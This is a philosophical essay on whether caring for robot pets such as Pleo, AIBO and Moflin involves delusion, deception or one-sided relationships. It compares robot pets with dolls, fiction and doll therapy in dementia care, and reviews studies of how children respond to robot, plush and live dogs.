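Sparrow calls the duty to see the world accurately weak because some self-deception does people good. Overestimating one's abilities, for example, can improve one's performance. He thinks the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. Even then, he says, calling the owner unethical is perhaps "over-dramatic", and "foolish" may be enough. He directs his moral criticism mainly at the people who design and make the robots, but also at those who give them as presents. Giving an ageing relative a robot dog is fine if it is treated like a television or a spinning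 top. If she starts to treat it as a real pet, the family has done her a disservice, and if they hoped or foresaw that she would, they have wronged her.

Sparrow supports this with a version of the experience machine thought experiment. In his scenario, a virtual-reality device convinces bedridden grandparents that they are going to parties, dancing and skiing, when they are lying in a drab room with hardly any visitors. He says that few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents knew the truth and preferred to stay connected. He takes this reaction to show that illusory experiences have no value in a human life.

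But much of that reaction may be due to the drab room and the missing visitors. If a grandmother whose family came every day spent an hour each evening on a ski slope she knew was virtual, hardly anyone would object. Karen is more like this grandmother, because she has a boyfriend and friends and knows what Pleo is. The thought experiment works better against a plan to give isolated people robots instead of company, which was Sparrow's main target. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) focus on that plan in *In the hands of machines* and call it unethical to try to substitute "robot simulacra" for genuine social interaction. They also propose that an important test of robots in aged care is whether older people would want them, which seems to give older people's wishes more weight than the grandparents' wishes had.

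### Knowing better

Sparrow expects most owners to know consciously that their pet is a robot. But he argues that they could love it as they would a real pet only if they believed it loved them back. In his view, owners who know it's a robot and still love it that way must subconsciously hold mistaken beliefs. So he would say that Karen, despite her repair work, subconsciously believes that Pleo has feelings.

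His only evidence for the hidden belief is the love it is supposed to explain, and there are other possible explanations. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. She doesn't unconsciously believe they are unequal, and would bet that they aren't. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, reports a similar argument about robots by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel. They hold that lifelike cues trigger emotional reactions directly, before anyone has worked out what the other party might be feeling, and that these reactions therefore don't require false beliefs.

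Drawing on earlier experiments, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that social robots activate instincts people have from infancy, such as treating things that have faces or move in a lifelike way as social beings. Even properly informed people may be unable to resist growing attached to a robot, just as viewers grow attached to television characters they know don't exist. If that is right, Karen's feelings are poor evidence that she is deluded, but her knowledge doesn't protect her from them either. Berzuk and colleagues doubt that people in her position can give meaningful consent to the interaction. This worry is about self-control and would remain even if she had no false beliefs.

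Weber-Guskar reports a proposal by Oliver Bendel that robots for personal relationships should remind their users from time to time that the robots are only machines. Casio already says something like this on its website. The reminder might help an owner who had lost track of the fact, but it wouldn't help Karen much, because she already knows it.

There is also some evidence from chatbot users. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app, remained aware of what they were talking to while experiencing real emotional depth. Most of the Replika users described their emotional connection as similar to those they had with people, or stronger. The exchanges felt real in the moment, but when the users stopped to think, they recognised that they couldn't be real. A defender of Sparrow could say that this feeling in the moment is the very belief he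 had in mind. Self-reports can't rule that out, and chatbots, unlike Pleo, can talk.

Owners' behaviour may be a better guide. If Karen goes away for a fortnight and leaves Pleo switched off in a cupboard without worrying about it, it's hard to argue that part of her expects it to be lonely. If she pays a neighbour to sit with it, Sparrow's diagnosis becomes more plausible. There are probably owners of both kinds.

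Weber-Guskar states the argument from self-deception in a general form and rejects it. According to the argument, a person can have an emotional relationship only with something she believes has emotions. Since robots have none, either other people have deluded her or she has deluded herself, and both are wrong. Weber-Guskar replies that the person may simply be imagining that the robot has feelings, as readers do with characters in a novel. This idea, which Weber-Guskar takes from the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, makes caring for a robot a kind of make-believe.

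She also points out two weaknesses in the comparison. Reading a novel is a break from ordinary life, whereas a robot may be part of its owner's daily routine for years. And a reader can't do anything to save Anna Karenina, while Pleo responds to what Karen does and may step on her foot when it "is bored". At most, these differences show that "imagining" isn't quite the right word for what Karen is doing, not that she has a false belief.

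### How much truth people owe themselves

Some owners are probably deluded. For example, a woman of eighty might more than half believe that her robot cat is pleased to see her. According to Sparrow, she is failing, if only slightly, in a duty to herself.

The philosopher Russell Blackford replied to Sparrow in *Robots and reality* (2012). In the abstract, he accepts that there is something seriously defective about a life lived in ignorance of important but unpleasant truths. But he says that people may need to misunderstand reality in some ways to be healthy and successful, and that it is unclear how much we should insist, morally, on seeking the truth.

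Blackford's point affects the duty to see the world accurately and the conclusion about manufacturers, which relies on that duty. It doesn't affect the claims that robots feel nothing or that the main benefits depend on a mistake. Blackford and Sparrow differ little in principle, because Sparrow already admits that the duty is weak and that self-deception is sometimes useful. They don't settle whether a mistake about a robot pet is serious enough to matter.

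How "important" a mistake is depends on how much of a person's life it affects. A man who doesn't know that his wife despises him is ignorant of something that affects nearly everything he does at home. The woman with the robot cat may be wrong only about the cat. If she began turning down visits to her daughter because she thought the cat would miss her, her mistake would become important. Sparrow could reply that he already objects to delusions that lead people to put time and energy into a worthless relationship. But whether the relationship is worthless is part of the dispute. To show that it is, he has to rely on his claim that robots are the wrong objects for affection, which has nothing to do with whether she sees the world accurately.

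Weber-Guskar uses "morality" for what people may demand of one another and "ethics" for advice on how to live well. In these terms, if the woman with the cat is deluding herself, she has at worst ignored some ethical advice, and only the people who sold or gave her the cat could have done anything morally wrong. Sparrow's own view of who is to blame is close to this.

Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, denies that relationships with robot pets involve sentimentality, even when the owner's emotional responses seem genuine and the robot doesn't seem to deserve them. If Rodogno is right, Sparrow has to rely on delusion alone and has no complaint against Karen.

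Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, doesn't mention Blackford, but his version of the argument is harder for owners like Karen to escape. He argues that kindness to a robot isn't real kindness. Following Aristotle, he holds that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works, and anyone with practical wisdom knows that a robot can't benefit from being stroked. He allows that a person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs. He also allows that someone who had reasonably mistaken a robot for an animal might be genuinely kind to it, though he thinks engineers are a long way from building a robot that could fool people for more than a moment.

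Sparrow does criticise deliberately seeking out such feelings. He finds it hard to see how patting a robot dog could express affection for real dogs, and says that people who choose to do such things are mistaking representations for reality, "or sometimes just substituting" them. A person can knowingly substitute one thing for another, so this criticism applies to Karen even if she has no false beliefs, conscious or unconscious. It is also milder than his 2002 criticism, which called the feelings involved "morally deplorable". He now describes acting out fantasies of good behaviour with robots as at best morally neutral.

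In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue*, Coeckelbergh (2021) replies to Sparrow and asks how much illusion would be a barrier to virtue. If illusion is the barrier, Karen doesn't face it. Sparrow would have to say that her practical wisdom fails in some other way, for example because she gives Pleo attention that could have helped someone, but the same is true of people who restore old clocks.

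### A whimper with nothing behind it

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist who studies how people relate to computers, thinks a robot's display of emotion is inauthentic. According to Danaher, she argues that robots that cry, laugh or express concern trick people into thinking the relationship is in some way mutual. She allows that simulated thinking might be real thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". For example, a program that simulates adding up a restaurant bill does add it up, but one that simulates being hurt by neglect isn't hurt. Turkle therefore considers any caring relationship that begins with such signals illusory.

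*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) gives the example of a robot that says it is sorry you had a bad day. You might well ask whether it really feels sorry, and among people, faking emotion can be manipulative. This robot seems to care about the person, whereas a robot pet more often seems glad that the person cares about it. When Moflin squeaks as its owner strokes it, the squeak suggests that the stroking changed how it felt.

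The same work considers what would make a robot's empathy authentic. It describes Lim's earlier argument that an authentic object must have the essential features of the original and be produced by the original methods. A theme-park castle with all the right towers would be more convincing if craftsmen had built it using eighteenth-century techniques. By this standard, a robot that whimpered because it was regulating a vulnerable body would be more authentic than one that whimpered on a timer. But the claim is about what makes empathy seem authentic to people, and a more convincing robot may still feel nothing. Turkle would have more reason to object to such a robot, because more people would believe it had feelings.

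Danaher thinks discussions like this lump together several kinds of deception. In external state deception, a robot misleads someone about the world outside it, for example by saying that nobody rang when somebody did. In superficial state deception, it signals a feeling or ability that it doesn't have. This category includes displayed needs with nothing behind them and nearly everything that worries Turkle. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals an ability that it does have, for example by turning its eyes away from its owner while filming her with another camera. Danaher regards hidden state deception as a form of betrayal and the most troubling of the three. He argues that superficial state deception usually isn't worrying and is best not thought of as deception at all.

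Danaher bases this on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. On this view, consistent outward behaviour can be enough, for moral purposes, to justify treating something as having a certain state of mind, without proof of inner experience. Nobody can observe a friend's affection directly, so we rely on how the friend behaves. If a robot consistently behaved exactly as an affectionate animal would, Danaher would not accuse it of faking merely because it lacked an unobservable feeling.

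A behaviourist can use Sparrow's defence of animal minds against him. In 2002 he wrote that people who spend time with animals naturally attribute complex mental states to them, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says these people are mistaken. He also wrote that people naturally attribute feelings to robots. He therefore needs a reason to trust people's natural reaction to dogs but not to robots. The best one available is that we know designers gave the robot its behaviour to get a response.

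Karen knows this in detail, and her case is awkward for Danaher. Suppose she discovers, while repairing Pleo, that it whimpers every forty minutes whatever happens to it. She has surely learned something about what the whimper means. Danaher can accept that, because whimpering that is unrelated to what happens to the robot isn't consistent with distress even as behaviour. But if Pleo always whimpered when a distressed animal would, he would have to say that her knowledge of the code made no moral difference, which is much harder to believe.

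His standard is also more demanding than it may sound. Someone who judged strictly by behaviour could conclude that Moflin doesn't need its owner in the way a dog does, because a neglected Moflin only becomes listless, while a neglected dog dies. The two approaches would lead to different conclusions only about robots far more like animals than any now on sale.

Knowing how a robot works helps most clearly against hidden state deception. Karen can't be deceived by a concealed camera if she knows where all the cameras are, but most owners have never opened up their robot.

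Even when a robot deceives people, the deception may not be wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it to, because deception depends on whether people end up with false beliefs. They hold that such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Sparrow, by contrast, would find something wrong with a robot that misled its owner even if it made her happier. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a position between them, arguing that a system that pretends to care is deceptive and therefore problematic unless the benefits are large enough to make up for it.

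In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, a review of 248 publications, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) found that some writers define deception as wrong, which makes it impossible to ask whether the benefits could justify it. They also report that the risk of deception may be especially high for people with dementia when the robot looks like a person or an animal. Berzuk and colleagues go further and call social robots "fundamentally deceptive", because they act as if they have feelings that they don't have. That description may be accurate for someone with dementia, but it doesn't fit Karen, who is no more deceived by the robot than a theatre audience is by a painted house on the stage.

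### One-sided relationships

If there is no deception, Turkle's remaining point is that the relationship isn't mutual. That remains true even if Karen knows it, and a critic may say that an emotional relationship in which only one side has emotions is defective for that reason alone.

Weber-Guskar discusses this as the argument from lack of mutuality. The relationships she has in mind develop through long interaction between two partners who have specific personal knowledge of each other, and they include lasting dispositions, such as enjoying time with the partner and being sad when things go badly for it. Pleo can take part in the interaction and may store information about Karen, but only Karen can feel enjoyment or sadness. Weber-Guskar thinks at least one premise of this argument, too, is unconvincing or open to debate. She also limits her defence to healthy, independent people who have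 robots in addition to friends and family, which leaves out many of the people Sparrow was worried about.

It is doubtful that every worthwhile emotional relationship has to be mutual. A man may visit his father every week for years after the father has stopped recognising him, although the father can still enjoy the visits. A better example might be someone who has tended the same garden for thirty years, worries about it when she is away and would be heartbroken to lose it. The garden feels nothing for her, but few people would call her devotion worthless or describe it as a friendship. If Karen thinks of Pleo in roughly this way, the lack of mutuality isn't a fault, but if she calls it her friend and means it literally, she is mistaken.

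Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, objects to such a neat division. He describes companions as significant others, usually people or animals, with whom one might have a reciprocal relationship marked by an emotional bond. He thinks a robot could be both a tool and a companion, and that insisting robots are just tools obscures this. Pleo responds but doesn't care, so whether it could be a companion in his sense depends on whether a reciprocal relationship requires caring.

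Karen also has complete control over Pleo, which she wouldn't have over a friend. *Digital Companionship* describes a woman who felt something like regret and loss over her chatbot, but who could also reset the emotional course of the relationship by herself, which nobody can do with another person. All the users in that research said that chatbots left gaps that only people could fill. Karen can switch Pleo off whenever it annoys her, and it can't refuse her company or leave. This control would make the relationship unlike a friendship even if Pleo had feelings, and it would then be a much more serious problem because she could mistreat Pleo.

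*UnHerd's Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) makes a version of the objection that doesn't mention deception. It argues that the duty and grief involved in caring for others "deepen" us, and that a robot dog offers only "cheap compassion". It quotes a comment from a web page promoting Tombot, a robot dog, by someone who has lost a real dog, can't face the heartbreak of losing another pet, and thinks a robot like this would be perfect. The commenter knows the robot isn't a living dog and wants it for that reason. Sparrow's charge of delusion therefore doesn't apply, but UnHerd's complaint does, because the commenter hopes to have the affection without the risk.

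Karen didn't avoid the risk. Pleo broke, and she grieved for it. If grief deepens people, hers should have deepened her to some degree. A critic can reply that only grief for a living creature does so, but would have to explain why. Pointing out that Pleo was a machine isn't enough, because Karen always knew that.

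## The argument from dolls and toys

A girl tucks up her doll, tells it not to be afraid of the dark, and gets cross with her brother when he steps on it. Nobody criticizes her for this, though Karen treats Pleo in much the same way. The parity argument builds on this comparison. A doll has no needs, but that doesn't make it wrong to care for one. So a lack of needs isn't enough to make caring for something wrong, whether it is a doll or a robot.

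A critic could object that caring for dolls is not always innocent. If a man of fifty set a place for his teddy bear every evening, his friends would worry. But they would worry that he believed the bear was hungry, or that he had nobody else to eat with. The bear's lack of needs would not explain their worry, because a child's teddy bear has no needs either, and people don't worry when a child pretends to feed it.

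The parity argument therefore refutes the general principle that caring for something without needs is always defective. It doesn't show that caring for a robot does anyone any good, that robots resemble dolls in other ways, or that robots have needs. Someone who dislikes robot pets can accept the argument and still look for another difference between robots and dolls.

Sparrow's 2002 paper discusses the robotic doll My Real Baby, which had fifteen "emotional states" and changed its behaviour according to how its owner treated it. The makers quoted a child psychologist who said that it could contribute to children's play fantasies in a way previously unimaginable. Sparrow wanted to know how it would shape those fantasies before anyone embraced it, but he thought ordinary toys and television raised similar questions. He wrote that, at that stage, the move from doll to interactive robot doll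 did not seem to raise any new ethical issue in itself. This is a large concession, because My Real Baby's needs were no more real than AIBO's. His complaint about AIBO therefore has to rest on its role as a companion and on the delusion he thinks that role involves.

The critic can also reply that the girl feeding her doll is pretending to meet pretend needs, and that she succeeds at that. The comparison helps Karen only if she is also pretending, and she might say she isn't.

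### Stumps and bears

The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the best-known account of this kind of pretending. Suppose two boys in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. The stumps are now props, objects that make things true in the game. Once the boys have agreed on the rule, the stumps determine where the bears are. If bracken hides a stump, then in the game there is a bear in the bracken, even if neither boy has noticed it.

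Walton held that something is true in a game of make-believe if the props and the rules require the players to imagine it. The players don't have to state the rules. A child who puts a doll in a basin may take for granted that, in the game, a baby is having a bath. Walton applied the same account to paintings, novels and films, which he also regarded as props.

In a game with a Furby, it can be true that Furby is hungry. A child who stops feeding it after two presses on the tongue has made a mistake, because a full meal takes at least six. According to Wiggins, a sign that a need is real is that people can be wrong about it. Walton's account shows that people can also be wrong about pretend needs, so the possibility of error doesn't prove that a need is real.

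Walton also argued, more surprisingly, that a man who grips his seat while green slime advances towards him on a cinema screen is not literally afraid of the slime, because he knows he is in no danger. He is afraid only in the game of make-believe. If the same is true of Karen, some of her sadness about Pleo is make-believe too, though she has also lost a real object she was fond of. Few people who have cried at a film will readily accept Walton's claim, and the arguments of philosophers and psychologists who apply the idea of fiction to robots mostly don't depend on it.

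### Robots as characters

The man in the cinema illustrates the paradox of fiction. People grieve for characters they know don't exist, yet it seems impossible to grieve for someone without believing that they exist. Rodogno uses proposed solutions to this paradox to defend people who have feelings for robot pets. If a reader who cries over a heroine's death needn't be confused or sentimental, the owner of a robot seal needn't be either. He then argues that even if the owner is being sentimental, what makes sentimentality bad is missing.

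Rodogno worries that the widespread use of artificial companions could lead people to lose valuable forms of life through which they define themselves. A possible example is a family that has always kept dogs but whose children grow up with robots instead. Dolls have never posed much of a threat of this kind, since hardly anyone chooses a doll over having children.

A difficulty for any such defence is that the owner may not be treating the robot as fiction. In *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, Kusano discusses Mizukami's version, which adopts Walton's theory of make-believe, and rejects it as a description of what people do with robots. Nobody says "let's pretend" before stroking a Moflin, but Walton's rules can be unspoken, so an owner might accept them by saying that her Moflin is lonely. But an owner who really believed it was lonely would say the same thing. Kusano also raises the possibility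 that people *ought* to regard social robots as fiction, for aesthetic reasons, which could be true even if many don't.

In *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, Sweeney (2021) proposes that a social robot is a mechanical object with a "fictional overlay", a character that the people around it create. Nobody has to announce a game. When someone pities a Roomba vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa, the frustrated needs and desires belong to the character, not the machine. This explains how a sensible person can feel sorry for a vacuum cleaner without believing anything false about it. The publisher's description of Sweeney's later book, *Social Robots* (2023), also refers to the overlay's "wants, needs and desires".

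Sweeney compares this with a child and a teddy bear. The bear's appearance may guide the child a little, but the child supplies the rest of the character. A robot's makers supply more, through its movements, looks and sounds, and she thinks people build the character on this base much as the child does. This account fits the Roomba, which has no face and wasn't designed as a pet, but it fits Moflin less well. An owner who concludes from Casio's emotion map that her Moflin is anxious has looked the feeling up, so she has hardly invented it.

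Her model also assumes that people can switch between being drawn in by the character and knowing that the robot is an object. She admits that separating the two takes some effort once they are intertwined. One of her main examples is PARO, a robot used with people with dementia, who may be the least able to make that effort.

The psychologist Herbert Clark and the robotics researcher Kerstin Fischer give the most detailed account in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). They place robots in the same family as dolls, hand puppets and ventriloquists' dummies, and argue that people can regard any of these in three ways. Sony's robot dog, for example, is a machine with a battery and a switch. It is also a prop, shaped and animated to look like a dog. And it depicts a character, Aibo, who gets cross and likes to play. When the robot stops moving, its owner may wonder whether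 Aibo has fallen asleep or the battery has run out. Both can be true, because "asleep" describes the character rather than the machine.

The same distinction applies to a robot pet's needs. The machine has an instrumental need for electricity, while the character's need for affection exists only in the fiction.

Clark and Fischer also explain why Karen can do things for Pleo that no reader can do for Anna Karenina. A theatre audience imagines itself in Hamlet's Denmark, but people with a doll or a robot imagine the character in the room with them, so they can do real things with it. If a humanoid robot kicks a ball to a man and he kicks it back, the ball and the kick are real. An owner who comforts a robot also puts in real time and effort, though the robot's distress is imaginary.

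Other researchers disputed this account in dozens of published commentaries. Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that it mixes two claims, a philosophical one that robots are depictions and a psychological one that people think of them as depictions. The first could be true without the second, because a robot could be a depiction, like a waxwork, and still fool people. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, observes that robots merge the character with the prop in a way that other depictions don't. An audience can see the ventriloquist who speaks for a dummy, but a robot's controls are hidden, so it seems to act by itself.

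Clark and Fischer's reply, *On depicting social agents* (2023), quotes Eng, Chi and Gray's objection that people see robots "as real social agents". It answers that saying something is seen as real implies that it isn't. This answer is weak, because a bank clerk can see a real gun as a real gun. And even if a robot is only a realistic imitation of an agent, some people may not realize this.

Feelings about fiction also tend not to make people act. Theatregoers don't climb on stage to save Polonius, for example. Clark and Fischer imagine a woman who rushes to call an ambulance when she sees a forklift truck injure a man, but who would take her time telling the owner if the truck had hit a robot. Sweeney cites a contrary case reported in the *Washington Post*. The American military was testing an insect-like robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. The colonel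 in charge stopped the exercise because he couldn't bear to watch the burnt machine drag itself along on its last leg, and he called the test inhumane.

Clark's counterexample is that he sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. But he gives up nothing by shouting, while the colonel gave up a useful test. The colonel's case shows that a robot can move someone to act on its behalf in a way that a film rarely does, even if he didn't believe the robot was in pain. This makes the comparison with fiction less reassuring than it first seems.

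### What a robot adds to the game

If robots differ from dolls in a way that matters, the difference might be who invents the need. A child decides that her plush rabbit is hungry, but Bandai designed the Tamagotchi to get hungry. Turkle contrasts projecting onto a doll with engaging with a robot. A boy dreading an injection may give his rabbit one first and tell it to be brave. The rabbit's fear is his own, and he can make it worse or end it whenever he likes. With a Furby, he has to find out what it seems to want. Sweeney reports Turkle's concern that a robot, unlike a stuffed toy, presents itself to a child as something that can feel.

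The boy may lose something if his toys always have needs of their own, because he will have less room to work through his own. But children also play by other people's rules when they play shop with a toy till or act out a favourite film, and nobody objects. Discovering what someone else wants is also closer to caring for a baby brother than making it up. Children also keep projecting when they are given a robot. Kismet, an early social robot, had eyes, ears and lips fixed to a bare metal frame, and Clark and Fischer mention a child who took the frame for hair. A company may invent particular needs for its own reasons, but that is an objection to the company's reasons and would apply equally to a doll that required expensive outfits.

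Unlike a plush rabbit, a robot can also make demands that nobody prompted. The original Tamagotchi beeped during lessons, and a child who had been thinking about something else had to decide whether to answer. This changes the play considerably, because the toy can start the game. But it doesn't neatly separate dolls from modern robots, since Moflin is far more sophisticated than a Tamagotchi and needs much less attention.

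Sparrow noticed that robot pets appeal to people partly because they needn't demand anything their owners don't wish to give. But people become involved with animals partly because animals make demands, so designers also program robots to sulk or ask for attention. He doubted that a robot could be both convenient and engaging. Tamagotchi and Moflin represent different choices between convenience and engagement.

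Whether the carer can stop the game may matter more. A child can drop her toy rabbit on the floor and go swimming, and nothing happens to the rabbit in the game unless she later decides that it was lonely. If she left the first Tamagotchi to go swimming, the program went on lowering its hearts, and by the rules of the game she had neglected it. She could have taken out the battery, but she might well have felt that she was killing it. An adult who wants to stop looking after a Moflin can switch it off.

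People also differ in whether they join in. Clark and Fischer describe an experiment in which Aibo greeted people who were about to direct it along a route. Some returned the greeting, and one asked how Aibo was, but another ignored it and told the robot to go straight. In other studies, 78 per cent of people responded to a greeting from a serving robot in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and 40 per cent responded to one from a robotic wheelchair. This suggests that taking part is often optional, at least with an unfamiliar machine, though it may be less optional for someone who has looked after the same robot for years.

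The remaining question is whether the carer believes the need is real. Clark and Fischer report that by the age of three or four, children can switch between directing a game ("Pretend I'm a witch") and playing a part in it, but that they don't separate fictional worlds from one another as adults do until they are seven or older. What children understand about robots at each age is an open question, Clark and Fischer say. So a four-year-old who is at ease with her rabbit may still be unsure whether a Furby's needs are real.

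Even older children may have no simple answer. In one study that Clark and Fischer discuss, ninety children and teenagers spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot, Robovie. Afterwards 60 per cent said that it had feelings, but 89 per cent said that a person could sell it. When asked whether it was a living being, 38 per cent wouldn't commit themselves. Clark and Fischer think the name "Robovie" was ambiguous, and that the children meant the character when they said it had feelings and the machine when they said it could be sold. That may be right, but some of the children may simply have believed that Robovie had feelings and not thought much about the ethics of selling it.

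| | Plush toy | Original Tamagotchi | Moflin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invents the need? | The child | Bandai | Mostly Casio, with additions by the owner |
| Does it make demands unprompted? | No | Yes, by beeping | Few |
| Can the carer stop the game? | At any moment | Only by neglecting the creature or removing the battery | Yes, by switching it off |
| Does the carer believe in the need? | Seldom | Probably seldom | Probably not, though some owners may half believe in it |

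By these tests, Moflin is in some ways closer to the plush toy than the Tamagotchi is, although the Tamagotchi is a much simpler machine, so a rule that allowed toys and forbade robots would be hard to justify on any of these grounds. A beeping toy that a child can't leave alone may be a nuisance or even a burden, which is a reason to give it a pause button. The burden doesn't depend on whether the creature inside is really hungry.

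Belief is different, because an owner who thinks a robot's or doll's needs are real is mistaken about the world, while one who doesn't is taking part in something like a game. Belief also affects whether she can stop, since someone who thinks that a robot will suffer may leave it on even if she could easily turn it off. But belief doesn't depend on electronics, because a doll with no moving parts can also produce it.

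### A doll taken for a baby

Some care homes offer lifelike baby dolls to people with dementia, a practice called doll therapy. Some residents know the doll is a doll and enjoy it. Others take it for a baby, perhaps one of their own, and feed it, rock it and ask visitors to lower their voices. These residents aren't playing, so the fact that ordinary doll play is innocent doesn't excuse the people who gave them the dolls.

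The main argument for letting a woman with dementia care for a doll is that it can comfort her. If she spends every afternoon searching for children who grew up fifty years ago, she may settle once she has a baby in her arms. The doll also gives her someone to look after, in a place where other people do nearly everything for her. If she found the doll herself and has grown attached to it, taking it away would be cruel. Telling her that it isn't a baby may achieve nothing, because she may forget within minutes or be upset afresh each time.

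Opponents object to the deception. A nurse who asks whether the baby slept well is encouraging a false belief in someone who cannot correct it. They also object that giving a doll to a grown woman treats her like a child. Her daughter may find the sight painful and say that her mother would have been mortified by it ten years ago. Staff may also give her the doll and then spend less time with her, though this misuse would not be an argument against using the doll well.

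These objections are stronger when someone puts a doll in a resident's arms and says "Here's your baby" than when someone leaves it on a chair and lets her make of it what she likes. Clark and Fischer say that a depiction consists of an object and a framework for interpreting it, such as the label on a statue. In a care home, the staff may supply that framework, and they are responsible for it even though they didn't make the doll. They can ask what she calls him without asserting that he is real. This isn't completely honest, but it avoids both insisting on a falsehood and correcting her to no purpose.

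The charge of indignity is harder to answer. Her earlier opinion of dolls deserves some respect, but so does her obvious contentment now, and people who knew her well may disagree about what she would have wanted. It seems wrong to let other people's embarrassment decide the matter while she is content, and equally wrong to offer every resident on the ward a doll because it keeps the afternoons quiet.

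A woman who believes that her doll is a baby may also be frightened that it won't eat or that it feels cold, and she may give it her lunch. The doll needs nothing, but its needs seem urgent to her and she can never meet them. The kindest thing may then be to end the arrangement gently, perhaps by offering to look after the baby for a while.

Sparrow would presumably object to doll therapy when staff intend or foresee that a woman with dementia will mistake the doll for a real baby, as he does with robot pets. The duty he says people have to see the world accurately can't be the reason, at least in her case, because she can hardly have a duty to do what dementia has made impossible. His objection would have to concern the people around her, and whether they are using her confusion for her benefit or for their own convenience.

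Whether an object contains a motor doesn't affect whether it is acceptable to let someone mistake it for a living thing. If it is wrong to let a woman with dementia mistake a doll for a baby, it is wrong for the same reason to let her mistake PARO for a living seal. If the doll is acceptable because it comforts her and nobody has pushed her to believe it is a baby, PARO may be acceptable too.

The motor still has practical effects. PARO moves and makes sounds when she strokes it, which may strengthen her false belief that it is alive, but may also keep her from fearing that it is dead. A robot that cried until someone comforted it would be much riskier. Staff can tell her that a silent doll is asleep, but they can't say that of a crying one. If she can't soothe it, she may be distressed for as long as it cries. Switching it off in front of her could be worse, because she would see the baby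 stop crying and go limp.

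## How people respond to toys, robots and animals

To compare how people respond to robots, toys and animals, researchers give them a robot and a plush toy, or a robot and a live animal, and record what they say and do. A child's answer to "Can AIBO feel happy?" is some evidence of what she believes about the robot dog, though she may be answering as part of a game. Her behavior, such as stroking AIBO or throwing it, is a different kind of evidence, and it doesn't always agree with her answers.

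### Preschoolers and two black dogs

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues describe sessions with 80 children, half of them between 34 and 50 months old and half between 58 and 74 months. Each child spent about 45 minutes with a black AIBO robot dog and a black plush dog called Shanti, which was roughly the same size. Some children met the robot first and others the toy. After two or three minutes of free play with each dog, an interviewer asked questions while the child kept playing.

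The interviewer asked every child whether each dog was alive and whether it could die. Half the children also answered questions about each dog's body and mind, such as whether it would eat a dog biscuit. The other half answered questions about friendship and moral standing, such as whether it was OK for the interviewer to hit the dog or to leave it alone for a week.

The children said much the same about both dogs. On average, 25 per cent answered as if AIBO were alive, and 20 per cent as if the plush dog were. About two-thirds credited each with mental states (66 per cent for AIBO and 64 per cent for the plush dog). The plush dog scored slightly higher on friendship (82 per cent to 76) and moral standing (67 per cent to 63).

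They behaved quite differently towards the two, however. Kahn and colleagues counted each type of behaviour on video:

| | AIBO | Plush dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection, such as petting, hugging and kissing | 294 | 310 |
| Exploration, such as inspecting it or moving its legs | 221 | 150 |
| Apprehension, such as flinching | 143 | 1 |
| Attempts at reciprocity, where the child expects a response | 683 | 180 |
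| Mistreatment, such as hitting, squashing and throwing | 39 | 184 |
| Animating it, such as making it hop or bark | 20 | 207 |

Affection was the only category without a statistically significant difference. (The paper gives the number of attempts at reciprocity with AIBO as 668 in another place, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

The children may have given similar answers about both dogs because they were playing make-believe with both. Kahn and colleagues doubt this because they think the children behaved as one would expect if they were treating AIBO as a live dog. They take the flinching as evidence that the children thought AIBO could be a threat.

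But several of these differences could arise just because AIBO moves. A small child may flinch when a toy car suddenly starts moving, without thinking the car is an animal. She has to make a plush dog hop towards a ball because it can't get there by itself, whereas AIBO can. And when AIBO is looking for a ball, it is reasonable to put the ball in front of it and say "Kick it!", since AIBO was designed to play with balls.

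University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), an early account of the same research, describes children tossing, squashing and sitting on stuffed animals, but stroking the back of AIBO, the robot dog, and petting it behind the ears. The children may have been showing AIBO consideration, but they may also have been careful with a hard, complicated machine that belonged to somebody else and cost about $1,500. People make soft toys to be squashed, and a child who throws one isn't necessarily being unkind to it, even within her game.

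The children's stated moral views don't explain their gentleness either, because they gave the plush dog at least as much moral standing as AIBO. Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, suggested that AIBO might be "confusing the boundaries between what's real and imaginary". That may be true of some children, but the interviews don't show it. A child who says that a plush dog can feel happy is probably pretending, and she could be pretending about AIBO too, or mean her answer more literally.

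Faunalytics' *Preschoolers' Interactions With Robots, Insects And A Dog* reports a similar difficulty. What the children said was sometimes at odds with how they reacted. They used psychological terms only for the real dog and the robot dog, not for the insects, so they don't seem to have applied words for feelings to the same things they called "alive".

### Older children and a live dog

In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, Melson, Kahn and colleagues compared the robotic dog with a live Australian Shepherd instead of a plush dog. They studied 72 children aged seven to fifteen, in three age groups. The children spoke about the two dogs differently, and more of them thought the live dog had the physical make-up of an animal. *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted therapy*, which reviews this research,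 reports that the children were also more likely to credit the live dog with sociality and a moral sense.

Even so, nearly half of the children gently petted AIBO at least once, despite its metallic surface, according to a digest by the British Psychological Society. They were also no more likely to say it was all right to hit the robot than to hit the dog. Older children tended to find AIBO less real.

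The children's answers about hitting are hard to interpret. A twelve-year-old who says you shouldn't hit AIBO may think that hitting would hurt it, that it might break, or that hitting things is bad behaviour. With the live dog, pain would be reason enough. The two answers were equally common, but that doesn't show that the children had the same reason for both. With only 72 children, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference in how common the answers were.

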